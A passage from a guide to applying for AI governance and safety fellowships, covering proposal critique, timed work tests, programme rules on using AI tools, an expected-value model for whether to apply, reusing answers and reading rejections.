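A selector would probably like the narrow question, the named office and the short output. The method is the weakest part. The applicant wants to count how many trivial faults the definition would catch, but companies don't publish their trivial faults. The other half of the test, checking that the definition fits a handful of known incidents, is too easy because the applicant will have read about those incidents before writing the definition.

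The legal claim that the AI Office "could settle the matter in guidance" also needs work. It is true only if the Act already covers these tests, because guidance can't create a new duty. The applicant also missed the end of Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a closed environment, so that exclusion may not apply, but a lawyer on the selection panel would expect the applicant to address it.

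Timing is also a worry. If the Commission opens investigations this winter, it may take a position before a summer fellow has finished reading, and safety staff at the two companies are unlikely to give interviews while the investigations last. The backup plan covers the interviews but not a change in how the law is interpreted. The 70% figure is unexplained, and may as well be cut if there is no room for a reason.

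The last sentence is good evidence that the applicant could do the work, yet the proposal makes no use of it. EU data protection law already requires companies to report many breaches within 72 hours, and someone who has handled such reports knows which ones were useful to regulators and which were a waste of time. The applicant could replace the two sentences on method with these:

> I would draft a definition from the Hugging Face break-in alone, then test it on the other incidents and on ten minor faults that I would invent with an engineer's help. I would also compare the definition with the EU's rules on reporting data breaches, and interview five lawyers who have worked with those rules.

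This version is more feasible, and few other applicants could have written it. It still doesn't solve the problem of timing, but the applicant could fix that by adding a sentence explaining that if the AI Office issues guidance first, the memo will test the Office's definition instead.

### One proposal or several ideas

If the form asks for one project, the applicant should describe one. If the form leaves this open, there is a case for two or three ranked ideas, because GovAI is interested in priorities and feasibility. A ranking shows the applicant's priorities only if it includes reasons. Three ideas in 300 words get about 100 words each, which is too little to explain a method, so the selector learns less about feasibility. GovAI does not say which format it prefers.

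A reasonable compromise is to spend most of the space on one proposal and a sentence or two on the alternatives. The applicant in the example might add:

> I also considered two other projects. A study of how to identify AI agents online may matter more in the long run, but it depends on technical standards that are still changing. A comparison of US state laws would be easier, but several groups already publish one.

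That takes about 45 words and shows that the applicant weighed importance against feasibility. It also avoids the bundling that the Cooperative AI Foundation warns about, since the applicant proposes to do only one of the three. A 200-word limit probably leaves no room for it, so a complete account of one project is the better choice. A complete account is also better in an application to a particular mentor, who mainly needs to know whether they would want to supervise that project.

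## Work tests, AI tools and how much time to spend

Applicants who pass the first round usually take a work test, in which they write on a subject the programme chooses. GovAI ran its paid work test for winter 2027 in August, a month before interviews. GovAI, IAPS and Pivotal do not publish descriptions of their tasks. Opportunities for Youth's *PivotalResearch Fellowship 2026 in London* (2026) lists Pivotal's as taking one to three hours, but it is a third-party listing and only a rough guide. The Horizon fellowship, a route into technology policy jobs in the US federal government, also has a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

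Applicants' accounts give some idea of the tasks, though mostly from technical programmes. One person spent three hours on a MATS work test that required a research proposal. The same person also applied to Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, and got essay questions from two organisations that host its fellows. For some questions, applicants had to give a view on a research agenda, and for others they had to propose new research questions. Another MATS applicant had to suggest explanations for events in a fictional AI scenario and decide which to follow up first, and thought the test was meant to identify people who reason well without being overconfident.

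### Practising with a one-page memo

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sends semi-finalists for its policy fellowships a choice of topics and gives them a week to write a one-page memo, a task that anyone can copy. In AAAS's *The STPF Application*, a former fellow recommends four parts, while warning that this is only one person's opinion: the main message, a brief background, the evidence, and a conclusion about implementation and why the issue matters.

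The fellow addressed the memo to the director of the US National Institutes of Health, a genetics expert, and so left out jargon from lung physiology, the fellow's own field. The memo's first sentence called for more training in science communication and described it as a relatively low-cost solution. The fellow then had to provide cost figures to support "low-cost". This suggests that any memo should drop adjectives from its opening sentence if the page has no evidence for them.

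A week is generous compared with most work tests, and the fellow later had only 30 minutes for some one-page memos at work. Applicants should therefore practise against a clock. No programme publishes a recommended time budget, but this one is reasonable:

| Step | One-hour task | Three-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions and sources | 15 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Choosing a recommendation and outlining | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
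| Drafting | 20 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Cutting | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Checking facts and instructions | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

Reading is the step most likely to overrun. When the time for it is up, the applicant should start the outline anyway and tell the reader what they didn't get to. They should also settle on a recommendation before drafting, because changing it halfway through means rewriting most of the page.

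For a first practice memo, an applicant could take two or three documents on whether the UK government should publish its test results before a company releases an AI model. The memo might open like this:

> The government should publish a one-page summary of each test before release, but keep confidential any details that would help attackers. I am about 75% confident of this, but I have not checked whether the government's agreements with companies allow it.

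The applicant can then show a friend only those two sentences and ask what the government should do. If the friend can't answer, the opening needs more work. The second practice memo should be on an unfamiliar topic, since a mentor may not let the applicant choose the topic.

### When interviewers return to the writing

A Google DeepMind researcher interviewed the Astra applicant and asked about a research proposal in the application. The applicant had not thought about the proposal for some time and called this a "big blunder", but still received an offer from Astra. An interviewer also caught the second MATS applicant off guard with a question about an essay. That applicant had spent a lot of time reading the interviewer's papers, which never came up.

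Applicants should keep a copy of everything they submit and reread it the day before an interview. It also helps to prepare an answer about the weakest part of each proposal and what they would now change.

### Rules on AI tools

MATS has the clearest rule on AI tools among the fellowships in this field. It forbids applicants to use large language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form explicitly permits it. It monitors for such use and may disqualify applicants. GovAI, IAPS and ERA do not mention AI tools in their public descriptions of how they select fellows, and *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) does not mention them either. The application forms and test instructions for these four fellowships may still contain rules.

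Other selectors' rules on AI vary widely. Chevening, a UK government scholarship scheme, bans AI-generated answers, uses detection software and requires applicants to confirm that they have complied, according to its *Can I use artificial intelligence/ChatGPT to help me write my application?* The UK Civil Service's *Guidance on the use of Generative AI (Gen AI)* lets applicants to its Fast Stream graduate scheme use AI to prepare, including for practice scenarios, but not during the tests. The University of Cambridge allows AI help with research proposals for postgraduate study if applicants acknowledge the content it generated, but bans AI in interviews, even for help with English. IASH, a humanities institute at the University of Edinburgh, accepts that AI can help applicants create a fellowship proposal.

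If applicants can't find a programme's rule on AI use, they should ask. Until they get an answer, it is safest to write without AI and use it only for practice. Ohio State suggests giving a chatbot the application and the fellowship description and asking it for interview questions. Current models can write specific, personal prose if the applicant supplies the details. This casts doubt on Ohio State's warning to students that AI alone will not win them a fellowship because essays have to be more specific and personal than AI can manage.

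### What AI does to writing as evidence

A good essay used to be evidence of ability partly because it took skill and time to write. If a chatbot can produce one in a minute, selectors find it harder to tell strong applicants from weak ones, and strong applicants lose some of their advantage. Economists are studying this problem in the wider labour market, for example in *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which examines cover letters. A fellowship application is harder to fake than a cover letter because it also involves references and interviews.

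This means that polished prose helps applicants less, and details that a selector can check help them more. A link to earlier work, or an exact account of what they did on a project, is still good evidence. Applicants should also be able to defend every sentence aloud.

Applicants can secretly use AI on an unsupervised remote work test, just as they can on an essay, and a short time limit may even favour those who do. Supervision software can also fail. One applicant to several fellowships had a session end without explanation during a timed test, and could submit only because they had recorded their own screen. ERA's first interview may be a better check. According to the Astra applicant, who also applied to ERA, candidates see a question, get 30 seconds to think and then record an answer of up to five minutes.

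Selectors could instead let everyone use AI and mark the result. That would test a skill fellows are likely to need at work, but it would reveal less about how applicants reason unaided. Selectors should publish whichever rule they choose. Otherwise, careful applicants who assume AI is banned have to compete with others who assume it is allowed.

### Whether an application is worth the time

Pivotal has published a simple model to help people decide whether to apply. It treats an application as a bet:

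EV = p × (S + I − F) − C + V

EV is the expected value of applying, and p is the chance of getting in. S is the stipend, I is the fellowship's intangible value (such as contacts, career progress and doing good), and F is the income the applicant would give up. C is the cost of applying, which is the hours spent times what an hour is worth to the applicant. V is the value of the information gained by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. Pivotal gives two invented applicants as examples.

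| Applicant | Chance | Gain from a place (S + I − F) | Cost of applying | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, four hours | 2% | £7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000 = £12,500 | £80 | +£180 |
| Professional, three hours | 10% | £7,500 + £10,000 − £16,000 = £1,500 | £180 | −£20 |
| Professional, two hours | 10% | £1,500 | £120 | +£40 |
| Professional applying for a senior place, three hours | 10% | £9,500 + £10,000 − £16,000 = £3,500 | £180 | +£180 |

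The undergraduate should apply despite having a fifth of the professional's chance of success, because they have much less to lose. Applying becomes worthwhile for the professional if the form takes one hour less. Häberli and colleagues explain that Pivotal later shortened its form, partly because Pivotal had learned from the model how much the time mattered.

The results are sensitive to the inputs. Pivotal's stipend for summer 2026 was £6,000, plus £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London. At £6,000, the professional would gain nothing from an ordinary place, so applying wouldn't be worthwhile however likely they were to get in. The undergraduate breaks even with about a 0.56% chance of acceptance, which is close to the overall acceptance rates at GovAI and IAPS. At programmes that selective, the decision depends mostly on whether the applicant is stronger than average, which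 is the hardest input for them to judge. The estimate of intangible value is also little more than a guess, and Pivotal thinks this value is usually the largest part of the benefit.

### Objections to the model

A reader who felt demotivated by low acceptance rates argued that the model is too optimistic because a few exceptional applicants may each have a good chance, while most have almost none. Many people also send as many applications as they have energy for, so each application takes the place of another, possibly to a programme with better odds. Such programmes are also more likely to offer an interview, which teaches the applicant more than a form rejection. Finally, repeated rejection is discouraging.

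Pivotal replied that applicants can account for most of this in the value they put on an hour. Someone who earns £50 an hour but enjoys applying might use £5, and an unemployed person who hates it might use £200. Pivotal thought what applicants would otherwise do during the fellowship matters much more, since the fellowship lasts over a hundred times as long as the application. It was less worried about lost information because it had given that information a low value. It also guessed that acceptance rates in the field had stayed roughly constant for two years, since its own places had grown from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

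Applicants' odds are skewed, but this doesn't change the calculation for someone who can't tell whether theirs are high or low. An applicant who is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 3.9% chance has a 2% chance overall, so the model's result is the same. The objection that the time could go to other applications is stronger. An hourly rate accounts for this only if the applicant has already worked out what the next-best application is worth, so it is simpler to compare programmes directly and start with the one that offers the most per hour.

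### Reusing text

The Astra applicant spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes. They got an offer from ERA after three and a half hours' work, but not from MATS, which took 22. They recommend polishing the general MATS answers first, because most other forms have similar questions. MATS asks for two answers of about 200 to 600 words each, which can be cut down for shorter forms. Astra also accepted the references and coding test score the applicant had already given MATS.

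Answers about experience and motivation are the easiest to reuse, but a section for a particular mentor usually needs new writing. The other MATS applicant wrote about 4,500 words for nine research streams in 20 to 25 hours. The applicant received eight rejections and one offer, from a stream run by OpenAI's safety team, and now recommends choosing three to five streams.

Applicants who reuse answers can also end up submitting AI-written text to a programme that bans it. For this reason, Northeastern University forbids its students to draft any part of a fellowship essay with AI, although it lets them use AI to edit and shorten their own text. Even edited text could be a problem at MATS, where the rule covers using AI to write any part of an application. Applicants should note which saved answers they wrote or edited with AI, and rewrite those if they can't find out what the next programme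 allows.

Later application stages may also overlap. In autumn 2026, ERA held interviews in late September and early October, IAPS expected to invite people to its written task by mid-October, and MATS assessed applicants from September to early November. In an earlier round, MATS gave applicants only about a week for its second stage, so keeping some evenings free would help anyone applying to several programmes.

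### What a rejection shows

A single rejection from a very selective programme is weak evidence about the applicant. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 20% chance that they are a strong candidate, and that strong candidates have a 10% chance of getting in while other applicants have a 0.5% chance. One rejection should lower the 20% only to about 18%, and five independent rejections to about 13%. But rejections are not fully independent if the applicant keeps sending the same essay, because the essay may be the problem.

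Programmes also disagree with one another and make mistakes. The Astra applicant got into ERA but not MATS. SPAR, an online research programme, rejected the same person from every project, although two mentors wanted to work with them. The mentors got in touch, and SPAR reversed the decision. Another person was turned down by several fellowships before getting into MATS, and later gave the first spotlight talk at its research symposium. These examples probably make persistence look more rewarding than it is, since people who never get in are less likely to write about it.

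The stage at which an applicant is rejected matters more than the wording of the rejection email. Someone who is always rejected after the first form should probably rewrite their answers, while someone who keeps reaching work tests needs timed practice. Applicants learn little from a rejection that praises their "profile". One former MATS fellow suggested that programmes support such praise with a letter of recommendation that other fellowships could use.

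### Publishing instead of applying again

After several rejections, it may be better to spend the next 20 hours on a project than on another application. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, an essay by someone who had spent about seven months mainly on applications, makes this case to people who expect powerful AI soon and have enough money to live on. It recommends choosing a risk, finding people who already work on reducing it and offering them specific help. It argues that people gain more competence from useful work than from repeated applications, which make them better at looking competent.

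Readers pointed out that people with children or debts can't work for nothing. One suggested finding four to eight hours a week alongside a job. Another objected that policy work is hard to start without contacts and credentials, and that newcomers to lobbying can do harm. The author replied that the help could be small and low-risk, such as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website.

That objection applies less to writing than to lobbying. An applicant can publish a careful response to a consultation or a think tank report without anyone's permission, and later use it as a writing sample. MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts and research findings to build a track record and earn strong references. It gives no figures on how much this improves their chances, and a hasty post could count against its author. Applicants who publish can also apply again, especially where the form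 is short and they can link to the new piece.
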